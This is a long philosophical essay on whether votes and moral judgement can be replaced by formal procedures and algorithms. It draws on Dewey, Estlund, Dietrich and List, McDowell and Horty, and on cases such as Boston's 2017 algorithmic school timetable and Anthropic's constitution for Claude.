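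Someone who thinks only results count can still prefer real referendums to predicted ones. Predictions go wrong, officials could tamper with them, and leaders have a reason to behave well if voters can remove them. John Stuart Mill also thought that taking part in public affairs educates people. If he was right, residents who held the referendum would understand their water supply better afterwards, so the results would not be equal. Sen's comprehensive outcomes also include how a result came about. If we judged results that way, two ways of deciding could never have the same result, and the claim that only results count would rule out very little.

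Other people use the instrumental view to argue against equal votes. Gibbons (2022) explains in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?* that voters who know little can vote against their own interests, and that politicians who want their support may give them the bad policies they ask for. Supporters of epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, therefore want to give better-informed citizens more power. *Rational Incompetence of Voters* (2025) replies that reasonable, knowledgeable voters can still choose badly when their information is lopsided, even if none of it is misleading, and that the same can happen to experts.

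### Dewey on taking part

In an early essay, *The Ethics of Democracy* (1888), John Dewey expected wise rulers to lose touch with what other people need, and so to stop being wise. He added that people could not be content with a good that came to them from outside, however complete it was.

Dewey later gave two kinds of reason for this. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he wrote that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. The perfect predictor removes this reason, because its forecasts already account for how each person is affected. It doesn't remove his other reason. He thought that people develop their abilities by helping to manage the institutions that affect them, and that doing so is part of a good life as well as a way to protect their interests. Similarly, a keen chess player would gain nothing from a program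 that made all her moves for her, even if they were the moves she would have made.

Chess is voluntary, however, and many people find council meetings tedious. Dewey's argument also gives limited support to the referendum, since marking one ballot paper among 100,000 develops few abilities. It applies better to schools, workplaces and neighbourhood committees, where a person can hear an objection and change a plan.

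The program might also depend on the habits it replaces. Residents who argue about water each time the council builds something have views it can predict. After 30 years of correct forecasts, their children might never have thought about water, and the children's predicted votes could reflect little more than which site was listed first on the ballot.

### Knowing better and being in charge

David Estlund, a political philosopher, accepts in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them, but he denies that this gives those people a right to rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. A doctor, for example, may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but she can only advise him.

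Estlund argues that a justification for giving someone authority must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise, so no group can rule on the grounds that it is wiser than the rest. One objection to giving graduates extra votes is that, as a group, they may share biases that nobody has yet identified.

Estlund doesn't think fairness alone justifies voting, because tossing a coin is fair too. He argues that democracy does better than chance at reaching good decisions, and that people can accept this without agreeing on who the experts are. He also doesn't think authority always needs actual consent. After a plane crash, a passenger may have to obey a flight attendant who is organising help for the injured, even if he refuses to accept her authority, because it would be wrong to refuse.

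Democracy itself may fail Estlund's test, since some apparently reasonable people reject majority rule. His objection applies less directly to the perfect predictor than to experts, because the council claims only that the program predicts the residents' votes, not that it is wiser than they are. If the residents had voted to use the program, and could vote to stop, it is hard to see what Estlund could object to. If the council bought it without asking them, they could reasonably ask what right the council had to replace their votes with a forecast.

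### Capriati and Danaher on government by machine

In *Fictional Mechanical Minds*, Capriati (2025) asks when people would accept a machine's authority. He imagines three people in a library who disagree about whether to close a window. They could toss a coin, fight, vote, or leave it to whoever sits nearest and knows whether insects will come in. People might favour voting just because it lets everyone take part, or because they think voters are instrumentally rational.

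His argument concerns people who think that some decisions are correct whatever procedure produces them, and that a government is justified by its ability to find those decisions. Such people have to believe that whoever decides is rational. Capriati argues that different beliefs about who is rational lead to different forms of government:

| Whom people assume to be rational | Form of government |
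|---|---|
| Each individual | Aggregative democracy, which adds up people's votes |
| The group, when its members reason together | Deliberative democracy |
| A machine | "Machine-government", in which a machine weighs people's preferences and makes the decision |

Capriati judges rationality by behaviour, so he sees no special obstacle to calling a machine rational. The perfect predictor would be a form of machine-government. His own example is the Habermas Machine, though it only drafts statements for people to vote on.

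Capriati's argument explains why someone who justifies democracy by the rationality of voters may have trouble refusing a more rational machine. It doesn't affect Dewey, who values taking part, or Estlund, who denies that finding the right decision is enough to justify a government. This kind of rationality also can't settle the library dispute. If two people are hot and one is cold, there is no suitable means to "what the group wants" until somebody says how to weigh their comfort. Capriati grants that a legitimate decision needs more than rationality, and mentions transparency and being able to check the decision.

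The philosopher John Danaher made those conditions central in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). By "algocracy" he means a system of government that relies on algorithms to collect, organise and help process the data behind decisions. He worries that citizens will be unable to understand or take part in these decisions, and that this will make the decisions less legitimate even if they are better. Good results make the problem harder, because they give people a reason to keep using the system. Danaher considers resisting algocracy and adapting to it, but doubts that either will fully work.

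A resident who suspects fraud in a referendum can watch volunteers count the ballots. If the council instead announces that a program has predicted 54 per cent for site B, she has no similar way to check the result, so she can't know if the program is perfect. But few residents can follow an engineer's model of a dam either, and most people accept that. They may not need to understand every calculation if they can see what the council was trying to achieve and challenge the result.

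### Two experiments on deciding

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz studied whether deciding matters to people, which is a separate question from whether they have a right to decide. More than 200 students in Zurich took part in pairs, each with a "principal" and an "agent". Whoever made the decision chose between versions of a project that favoured one or the other of them, and also chose how much effort to pay for. More effort made success more likely. The principal could keep the decision, or hand it to the agent and set a minimum level of effort. If she sets this minimum carefully, she should be indifferent between deciding for herself and having the agent decide and put in only the minimum.

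The researchers then presented both options as ordinary lotteries, with the same chances and payoffs but no decision to make, and measured the certain sum that each was worth to the principal. If she cared only about the payoffs, the two sums should have been equal. On average, the lottery that matched handing over the decision was worth 16.7 per cent more. A principal who could get a lottery worth 100 by deciding for herself would therefore have let the agent decide only if that gave her a lottery worth about 117.

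This is good evidence that people will pay to keep the right to decide, but it does not show whether they do so because they enjoy deciding or because they dislike depending on someone else. The agent also had interests of his own, so the principal might be less bothered by a program that always chose what she would have chosen.

In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman tested whether people respond differently to a rule they have voted for. More than 200 students at Brown University played a prisoner's dilemma for money in groups of four. After ten rounds, they voted on whether to fine anyone who failed to cooperate with a partner who did. The fine made cooperation the best reply to a cooperative partner, but not to an uncooperative one. A computer then chose at random whether to count the votes and, if not, whether to impose the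 fine. The players learned what had happened and played ten more rounds.

In the first of these rounds, about seven in ten players cooperated when their group had voted for the fine, compared with about half when the computer had imposed it. Groups that vote for a fine may contain more cooperative people, so the researchers also compared just the players who had voted for it themselves. About eight in ten of them cooperated when the fine was imposed by vote, compared with fewer than six in ten when the computer imposed it.

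The vote may have worked partly by giving people information. A player who hears that the fine won a vote learns that others wanted it, and so has more reason to expect them to cooperate. If that explains the whole effect, a council with a perfect predictor could get the same result by publishing the predicted votes, but this would not work if people cooperate because they chose the rule themselves.

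Laboratory games cannot show how much either effect matters in a town. A single vote often decides the result in a group of four but almost never does among 100,000 voters. The students risked small sums for an hour or two, had no history with the authority that made the rules, and could not organise against it. The experiments also cannot show that people have a right to decide. People will pay for things that nobody owes them, and a resident who would happily let the council decide may still be entitled to a vote.

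### The Boston school timetable

In 2017 Boston's public schools tried to use an optimiser to change the hours of most schools in the city. Three researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already used one to redesign the bus routes. According to *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019), the new routes took 50 buses off the road and saved almost $5 million a year without making the average ride longer.

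School hours affect the cost of buses because one bus can serve three schools in a morning if they open at different times. Most of the existing hours dated from 1990. About 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00, although teenagers find it hard to fall asleep early. Among elementary pupils, 33 per cent finished after 4:00. Elementary schools also tended to start later in richer neighbourhoods.

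The district first asked parents and staff to rate start times between 7:00 and 9:30 on a scale from 1 to 7. The team rescaled the answers so that each person's favourite time scored 1 and least favourite scored 0. This stopped generous raters from counting for more, but it removed information about how strongly people felt. A parent who would lose her job if school started at 7:15 and a parent who merely disliked early mornings could both end up with a score of 0 for that time. People disagreed even within a single school, and a small rise in the average score could require dozens of extra buses.

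The district therefore stopped trying to maximise the score and chose broader aims based on a public consultation. It wanted later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, priority for schools with many special-education pupils, bus savings that it could spend in classrooms, and a fair distribution of the benefits. The district chose a weight for each aim. The program then scored timetables by how badly they did on each one and looked for a timetable with the smallest weighted total.

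The proposed timetable would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that it would free as much as $18 million for classrooms. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman, puts the savings at up to $15 million. It adds that about 54 per cent of students in each major ethnic group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the most popular hour. Under the existing timetable, 39 per cent of white students started in that hour, and they were the only group for whom it was the most common start time.

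The school committee approved the change on 6 December 2017, and families learned their own schools' hours the next evening. The Boston radio station WBUR reported that 105 of the 125 schools would get new times, with seventeen opening at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later (*After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back*, 2017). One elementary school would send children home at 1:55 instead of 4:10. A father there, an attorney who sometimes works late, said his five-year-old might have to spend 11 hours a day at school.

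A petition gathered more than 8,000 signatures. Parents carrying signs such as "Families over algorithms" filled a committee meeting, and five city councillors asked for a delay. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable. In a letter quoted in WBZ NewsRadio's *Boston Public Schools Not Changing School Times* (2017), he admitted "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". He announced his resignation the following June, after several other controversies.

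#### Why did it fail?

Chang's letter suggests that the objective was wrong. Keeping changes small was not among the district's main aims, though the team lists it in its appendix as one of the possibilities it explored. Suppose that moving a school's start time from 9:30 to 7:15 improves the total by 3 points. Without a penalty for change, the program makes the move. If it subtracts 2 points for each hour of change, the penalty is 4.5 points and the school keeps its 9:30 start. But Goodman points out that more stability would have meant less equity, since richer areas already had many of the best times.

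Others blame the consultation. The district held 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 people in all, but families had not seen how its aims would affect their own schools. They objected once they could see the result, as people had with Oregon's list of treatments. Roy Karp's three-year-old daughter used a feeding tube and travelled to school with a nurse. Her school would start at 7:15 instead of 8:30, although the district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile children. Karp called the announcement a fait accompli, and he quoted the saying "You can't get to a good place in a bad way" in *BPS Parent*, his article for a local newspaper.

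Danaher's worry about decisions that nobody can follow applies only partly here. No parent could have repeated a search through what an official called 1.8 octodecillion possible arrangements. But parents could see that a school would open at 7:15, and the district could have let them try different weights. WBUR noted that the district's suggestions for coping included after-school programmes and transfers, but not rerunning the software for a single school.

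A third explanation is that the losers were louder than the winners. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had co-signed an article criticising the district. He changed his mind after meeting the researchers, who showed him a photograph of the protesters. Ito recalls in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that nearly all of them were white, though only about 15 per cent of families in the school system were. He thinks contented families paid less attention, and that people would have agreed the timetable was better overall if they had understood its aims. That is a claim about hypothetical consent, and a parent could agree with it and still refuse to send a child to school at 7:15. The protesters' privilege also doesn't fully explain the opposition. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, opposed the plan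 because poorer families had less flexibility to adjust to new hours.

All three explanations may be partly right. The district kept the team's bus routes, so the use of an algorithm alone probably did not cause the revolt. A timetable with smaller changes might have survived the same consultation, and families might have accepted some large changes if they had helped to choose them. The withdrawal does not show whether smaller changes or a say in the choice would have mattered more.

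San Francisco is a partial comparison. Two of the MIT researchers, Delarue and Martin, later worked there with Zhen Lian and gave officials tools for exploring thousands of acceptable timetables. An article from UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, reports that the program could produce a new timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. Officials could tick constraints in a spreadsheet and see what was possible. The city adopted new hours in 2021 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year. A student poster, *Surprise?* (2023), gives families' average satisfaction as 3.26 out of 5, with 3.41 for Asian families and 2.98 for African American families.

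*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) attributes Boston's failure to people feeling excluded, and contrasts it with San Francisco, where parents and principals could explore the trade-offs. Their involvement may well have helped, but the two cities differed in other ways. San Francisco's schools were teaching online when officials chose the new hours, so families were already out of their usual routines. California had also passed a law requiring later starts for older students, which meant protesters could not simply demand to keep the old timetable.

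## Can everything that matters be put into formal terms?

Families in Boston objected to large changes in their schools' hours, and the district's program could have taken the size of each change into account. Some critics of formal methods go further and claim that some things that matter in a decision cannot be put into any formula, however carefully designed.

*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) proves that two pieces of information are enough to represent a very large class of moral theories: which properties of the options matter in each situation, and which combinations of properties outweigh which others. This counts against the claim that some of what matters can't be put into formal terms.

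### A theory in two parts

In this framework, a moral theory sorts the options available in a situation, which Dietrich and List call a context, into permissible and impermissible ones. To represent the theory, one lists the properties that matter in each context and then ranks sets of those properties. An option is permissible if its set of these properties ranks at least as high as that of every other available option.

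Suppose that two properties matter to the council:

- *Agreed:* everyone whose home the reservoir would flood has agreed.
- *Cheapest:* no other adequate site costs less.

Nobody lives at site B, so B always counts as agreed. The council ranks a site that is both agreed and cheapest first, then one that is only agreed, then one that is only cheapest, and last one that is neither.

| Context | Properties of site A | Properties of site B | Permissible site |
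|---|---|---|---|
| The households refuse | Cheapest | Agreed | B |
| The households agree | Agreed, cheapest | Agreed | A |

The residents' agreement is now part of the formula, and nobody had to give it a price. If the council thought a huge saving could justify overriding a refusal, it could add a property such as "saves at least 500 million" and rank that above "agreed".

Whether a site counts as agreed depends on both the site and the context, since the same households might refuse one year and agree the next. Properties like this allow the framework to represent theories that lie beyond Brown's limits on consequentialising. Dietrich and List use Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who must not choose the largest slice of cake on offer. Offered large, medium and small slices, she may take either of the smaller two. If the large slice is gone, she may take only the small one. No fixed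 ranking of the slices can produce both results, because the medium and small slices would have to tie in the first case but not in the second. Both results follow if the only property that matters is being the largest slice on offer, which counts against a slice.

### What the class excludes

Whether a theory fits the framework depends on which properties people are willing to consider. Suppose the council considers only cost and agreement, and two valleys are alike in both. A theory that permits flooding the northern valley but forbids flooding the southern one does not fit, because neither property distinguishes them. The council could also consider whether a valley is in the north, but somebody would have to believe that this might matter.

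Some theories do not fit because of how their verdicts combine. A council that followed the three voters whose majority preferences formed a cycle might reasonably treat all three options as permissible when all are available. But if each option has the same properties in every context, the basic rule permits none, because each loses to one of the others. Dietrich and List point out that a different rule, which permits whatever beats or ties with the most options, would permit all three. For sets of properties that nobody can rank, like those of the householder's flat and cottage, they offer another rule, which permits any option that no other option beats.

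One could also include every theory by admitting every possible property. "Being site A on this occasion" would then count as a property, and the council could declare that it outweighs "being site B on this occasion". If this is allowed, any list of verdicts fits the framework, even one made by tossing coins. Dietrich and List accept that such a representation explains nothing. They say that people must decide, at least provisionally, which properties are serious candidates before it is useful to ask whether a theory fits. Even with the theorem, then, people still have to judge what could matter.

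### The same verdicts for different reasons

A second council might not care whether people agree but hate being sued. It would replace *agreed* with *nobody will sue* and keep the same ranking. If every household that refuses sues, and no others do, the two councils will always choose the same site. Both would spare the valley, but the first would do so because the people there refused, and the second to avoid a lawsuit.

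Dietrich and List compare this with science, where two theories can predict the same observations but explain them differently. Some philosophers think that when moral theories agree on every act, it matters little which is right. Dietrich and List reply that anyone who cares about reasons should disagree, and that a good representation should include a theory's reasons as well as its verdicts. A householder would probably agree with them. She has reason to trust the first council more, since a new law against such lawsuits would end her protection from the second.

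The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, questions how much the framework reveals about reasons. His blog post is mostly about their related account of preferences, in which each situation "selects" the properties by which a person compares her options. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model that selected cup colour would predict her choice just as well. Dietrich and List could say that a property is selected only if it is one of her reasons, but then they could not also explain reasons as selected properties.

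Schwarz also argues that they model only one of two kinds of reason. A person who carries an umbrella in the rain ultimately cares about staying dry. The rain is a reason to carry the umbrella because it affects whether the umbrella will keep her dry. Similarly, a forecast of drought is a reason to build a reservoir, although nobody on the council cares about forecasts for their own sake.

The second gap seems easier to fill, because expected-utility theory already describes how facts such as forecasts bear on the things people care about. The first gap matters more here. The council can use the framework to state its reasons once it knows them, but not to discover them.

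### Going on without a rule

Dietrich and List's council ranks its sets of properties before it meets a new case. In *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell (1979) denies that an adult's moral outlook could take this form. His view has ancient roots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests that Aristotle, who thought moral generalisations hold only for the most part, was the "forefather" of particularism. Particularist views give moral principles a small role or none.

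McDowell uses the example of a kind person, who pays attention to other people's feelings. Sparing someone's feelings can be wrong if it means violating somebody else's rights, and to be reliably kind, she must recognise such cases. McDowell thinks that nobody can write down what she knows as a set of rules. However subtle the rules were, there would be cases where applying them mechanically seemed wrong to the person who wrote them, even if she had not changed her mind.

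Suppose a councillor adopts the rule that the council may never flood a home without its occupier's agreement. A protester then moves into an empty barn at site B and calls it his home. The councillor may feel sure that she didn't mean the rule to cover him. She can add an exception for people who moved in to stop the dam, but then she learns of a woman who moved in for that reason 20 years ago and has raised a family there. McDowell expects such cases to keep appearing.

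McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the objection that, if no rule connects the councillor's judgements, she is making up her mind each time rather than being consistent. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and he does so correctly as far as 1000. He then writes 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. Nothing he wrote earlier could have ruled this out.

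McDowell thinks we are right to expect people who are adding 2 to write 1002 after 1000, but that we misunderstand why. We imagine that a mental mechanism makes them follow the rule, but in his view our confidence rests on people's shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. If even arithmetic depends on that shared sense, a moral judgement can depend on it too and still be consistent.

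This answers the objection, but it does not show that morality has no complete set of rules, since "add 2" is a rule too. McDowell's conclusion therefore relies mostly on his claim about exceptions. That claim fits most people's experience of writing rules, but nobody has tested every possible rule.

McDowell's account of conflicting concerns challenges a fixed ranking more directly. A man misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. He knew about both, but his friend's trouble stood out for him as the fact to act on. A general ranking of friends above parties would not explain this, because on another night the party might be his daughter's wedding, and he might go. McDowell also thinks that some considerations drop out instead of being outweighed. When a brave person stays to help in a fire, the danger is no reason at all for her to leave, rather than a reason that her duty outweighs.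 Dietrich and List could represent this by leaving danger off the list of properties that matter in that context, but someone would first have to recognise what kind of context it was.

### When a feature changes sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues that the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. In a passage that Dietrich and List quote, he says that an act's being against the law is usually a reason not to do it, but can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against that law. Agreement can also count either way. It counts in favour of building at A if every household in the valley has agreed to move, but against accepting the construction firms' bids if every firm bidding for the contract has agreed on the price.

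Dietrich and List's framework can represent such cases because it allows both atomistic and holistic theories. In their terms, a theory is atomistic if adding the same further properties to two sets never changes which set ranks higher, and holistic if it sometimes does. One can often make a holistic theory atomistic by dividing the properties differently, for example by replacing "agreed" with "agreed to give up something of their own" and "agreed not to compete", each of which always counts the same way. So Dancy's claim depends partly on how finely one describes the features, though he could fairly ask how anyone would know where to divide them without having judged the cases first.

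The number of judgements needed also depends on whether the properties interact. Ten properties that a site may have or lack produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. If each property has a fixed weight, ten numbers are enough to rank them all. If a property's effect can depend on the others, somebody may have to place each combination separately, and with 20 properties there are more than a million. A council could set fixed weights in an afternoon, but it could never work through a million combinations one at a time.

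### Patterns and defaults

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think morality must have more order than particularists allow. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they describe learning about an act in stages. We hear that it broke a promise and judge it wrong. We then learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judge it right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and judge it wrong again. At each stage, an ordinary description of what happened changes our view.

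Their argument against particularism starts from how people learn the words "right" and "wrong". A child hears adults apply these words to some acts, and later applies them herself to acts she has never seen. If right acts had nothing in common that one could describe in non-moral terms, they argue, she could not have learned from the adults' examples how to apply the words to new acts. Since people do learn these words, there must be a pattern.

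McDowell could reply that perhaps only people who share certain concerns can see the pattern. Mocking a stammer, drowning a kitten and leaving one child out of a game are all cruel but have little in common physically, and someone who did not understand why cruelty matters would struggle to name a fourth example. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) offers what he calls a limited defence of the view that moral terms pick out no natural pattern.

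Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, people may be able to learn a pattern without being able to state it. Most of us recognise our friends' faces but could not write instructions that would let a stranger pick them out of a crowd. The argument gives good reason to expect some order in moral judgements, but it does not give the council a rule.

The philosopher John Horty makes a different reply in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007). He uses default logic, one of the non-monotonic systems in which new information can defeat an earlier conclusion. A default is a rule about what normally follows from something, and in Horty's theory a reason is the condition that sets off a default. The council might adopt three:

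1. If the households have agreed, the council may normally flood the valley.
2. If the dam would endanger a town downstream, the council normally may not flood the valley.
3. If the households agreed because of threats, set default 1 aside.

It also gives default 2 priority over default 1. Suppose the households agree freely but the dam would endanger a town. Defaults 1 and 2 conflict and default 2 prevails, so the danger *overrides* the agreement. The agreement is still a reason to build, but not a strong enough one. If the households agreed because of threats, default 3 removes default 1 from consideration. The threats *undercut* the agreement, so it is no longer a reason to build, even if nothing else counts against the dam. A formula that only added up weights would obscure this difference. Horty also lets people reason about the priorities themselves, so the council could have a default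 about when safety comes first.

Horty applies this to Dancy's argument. In one of Dancy's examples, if something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Horty can represent this with one default for ordinary conditions, a second that sets the first aside for people who have taken the drug, and a third that lets those people conclude that a thing that looks red is blue. General rules can therefore explain why the same fact supports different conclusions in different cases, so such variation does not prove that morality has no principles.

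That seems to answer Dancy's argument correctly, but it does not address McDowell's prediction. The logic derives conclusions from whatever defaults the council supplies. If the council has never thought about threats, it will not have supplied default 3, and the logic will permit it to flood the valley on the basis of forms that people were afraid not to sign.

### Recording a judgement and making one

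All of these methods can record a judgement that somebody has already made. A councillor who decides that the protester's barn does not count as a home can add a property or a default that gives this result. To produce the judgement itself, a method would have to reach it from a description written by someone who had not yet decided whether the barn counts as a home.

Suppose a clerk has the council's table of properties and must decide about a house whose tenant agrees to leave and whose owner refuses. The table doesn't specify whose agreement counts. He could apply it mechanically if someone told him whether the house had the property *agreed*, but that is what he has to decide.

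A formula can be useful even if people must make judgements before they can use it. Deduction and arithmetic need outside premises too, and a formula can go beyond the judgements that went into it. If the council has ranked agreement above cost because of one valley, that ranking also gives a verdict on the next valley before anyone has formed an opinion about it. If the councillors dislike that verdict, they have learned either that they left something out or that they are being inconsistent.

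This answers critics who say that a formal procedure cannot take account of whether people have agreed or whether an act is a good idea. It does not answer those who say that someone must exercise judgement before the procedure can begin, and again whenever its terms do not clearly cover a case. The second claim is weaker, but it is probably what many of the critics meant.

Joseph Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing fits this division of labour. The councillors choose when they rank agreement above cost, and the clerk decides when he applies the table. In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy.

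In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum called it obscene even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, a question he attributed to John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research. He mainly argued that computers ought not to do certain things, whether or not they can, because a machine's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns. McCarthy, in a hostile review, called the book moralistic and incoherent.

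Dietrich and List's theorem gives some support to McCarthy's view of what can be represented, since we could tell a computer much of a judge's moral theory. But we could tell it only what somebody had already put into words, and McDowell doubts that this would ever include everything the judge knows. The theorem also does not affect Weizenbaum's claim about what computers ought not to do, since a person might accept that a program would pass the same sentence as a judge and still want a human being to be responsible for it.

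### Recht on the limits of calculation

Benjamin Recht's *The Irrational Decision* is about which problems suit calculation. Recht is friendlier to formal methods than his title suggests, and argues that mathematical methods have "sweet spots" where they work remarkably well. His friend Henry Farrell quotes him in *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them* as preferring to write about the limits of technology rather than its harms.

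Computer chip design is one problem that has been successfully put into formal terms. Engineers simplified the task by building chips from standard parts, then used optimisation to find good arrangements that nobody would have noticed. Better chips could run more demanding programs, which helped engineers design still better chips. Poker is a more doubtful success. The computer scientist Daphne Koller found ways to make the game much easier to solve, but eventually gave up game theory because she thought understanding the world was more important than bluffing perfectly. In simulations of complex systems, she found that treating people's decisions as random got her 90 per cent of the way to a solution. Professional poker players, meanwhile, began to memorise tables of expected values so that they could play more like the programs.

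The poker players suggest how a formula can appear to capture everything that matters. If people change their behaviour to suit the formula, it will describe them better, even if they have given up something they used to value. Farrell's review of Recht's book says it explains machine learning better than either enthusiasts or those who dismiss the technology as useless, though he doubts Recht's claim that most books on technology treat it as wholly good or wholly bad. *How We Became (Ir)rational*, a favourable review in Reboot, which has a member Recht advises, says his real opponents are people who would have us "compute our way to utopia". Recht answers them that every optimisation problem rests on human choices.

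That is true, but it does not show where calculation should stop, because the problems it solves successfully also depend on human choices, such as the choice of the chip's standard parts. Recht's conditions for using optimisation, such as a measurable objective that the stakeholders accept, are more useful, but meeting them may not be enough. Engineers who write compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, have clear and measurable aims such as speed and low memory use. They still rely largely on rules of thumb, because finding the best translation would take too long. Recht also suggests that experts who act under pressure know things that scientific methods do not capture, but he leaves open what these other ways of knowing are. His suggestion is close to McDowell's view of the virtuous person.

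### Anthropic's preference for judgement

The AI company Anthropic faced a similar choice between setting rules and training good judgement when it wrote a "constitution" for Claude, its family of language models. The Prindle Institute's *Three Moral Puzzles in Claude’s Constitution* quotes its answer: "We generally favor cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures." Anthropic defines good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation" combined with the practical wisdom to apply them in real situations, rather than as a fixed set of correct answers.

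Anthropic does keep some rules. It lists "hard constraints", things Claude should never do, and tries to explain its reasons in the hope that Claude will agree. This resembles the view that judges should use discretion in most cases but follow firm rules where a mistake would be terrible.

The document describes what Anthropic hopes for and is not evidence that Claude has good judgement. The main doubt in the Prindle Institute's essay is whether a system that can imitate moral judgement is actually exercising it. The essay uses a comparison from Aristotle, who observed that a person can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or because someone told him what to say, but is a grammarian only if the sentence comes from his own knowledge of grammar. Similarly, Claude might give the same answer as a wise person without reaching it in the same way.

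Claude also complicates the contrast between judgement and formal procedure. A language model does arithmetic on an enormous set of numbers, so in one sense it follows fixed steps throughout. But its developers did not write those numbers as moral rules, and nobody could read them as a list of properties and weights. If such a system judged well, critics who say that no mechanical process could produce good judgement would be wrong, but McDowell could still be right that nobody can write moral knowledge down as principles.

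This way of capturing judgement has a drawback that Dietrich and List's framework does not. A resident who reads the council's table can see that agreement outranks cost, and can object. If the council consulted a language model instead, she could ask the model for its reasons, but as the Prindle Institute's essay points out, the reasons it gave might not explain what it did. Testing the model on many cases would not reveal its reasons either, because different reasons can lead to the same choices, as they did for the council that respected refusals and the council that feared lawsuits, which always chose the same site.
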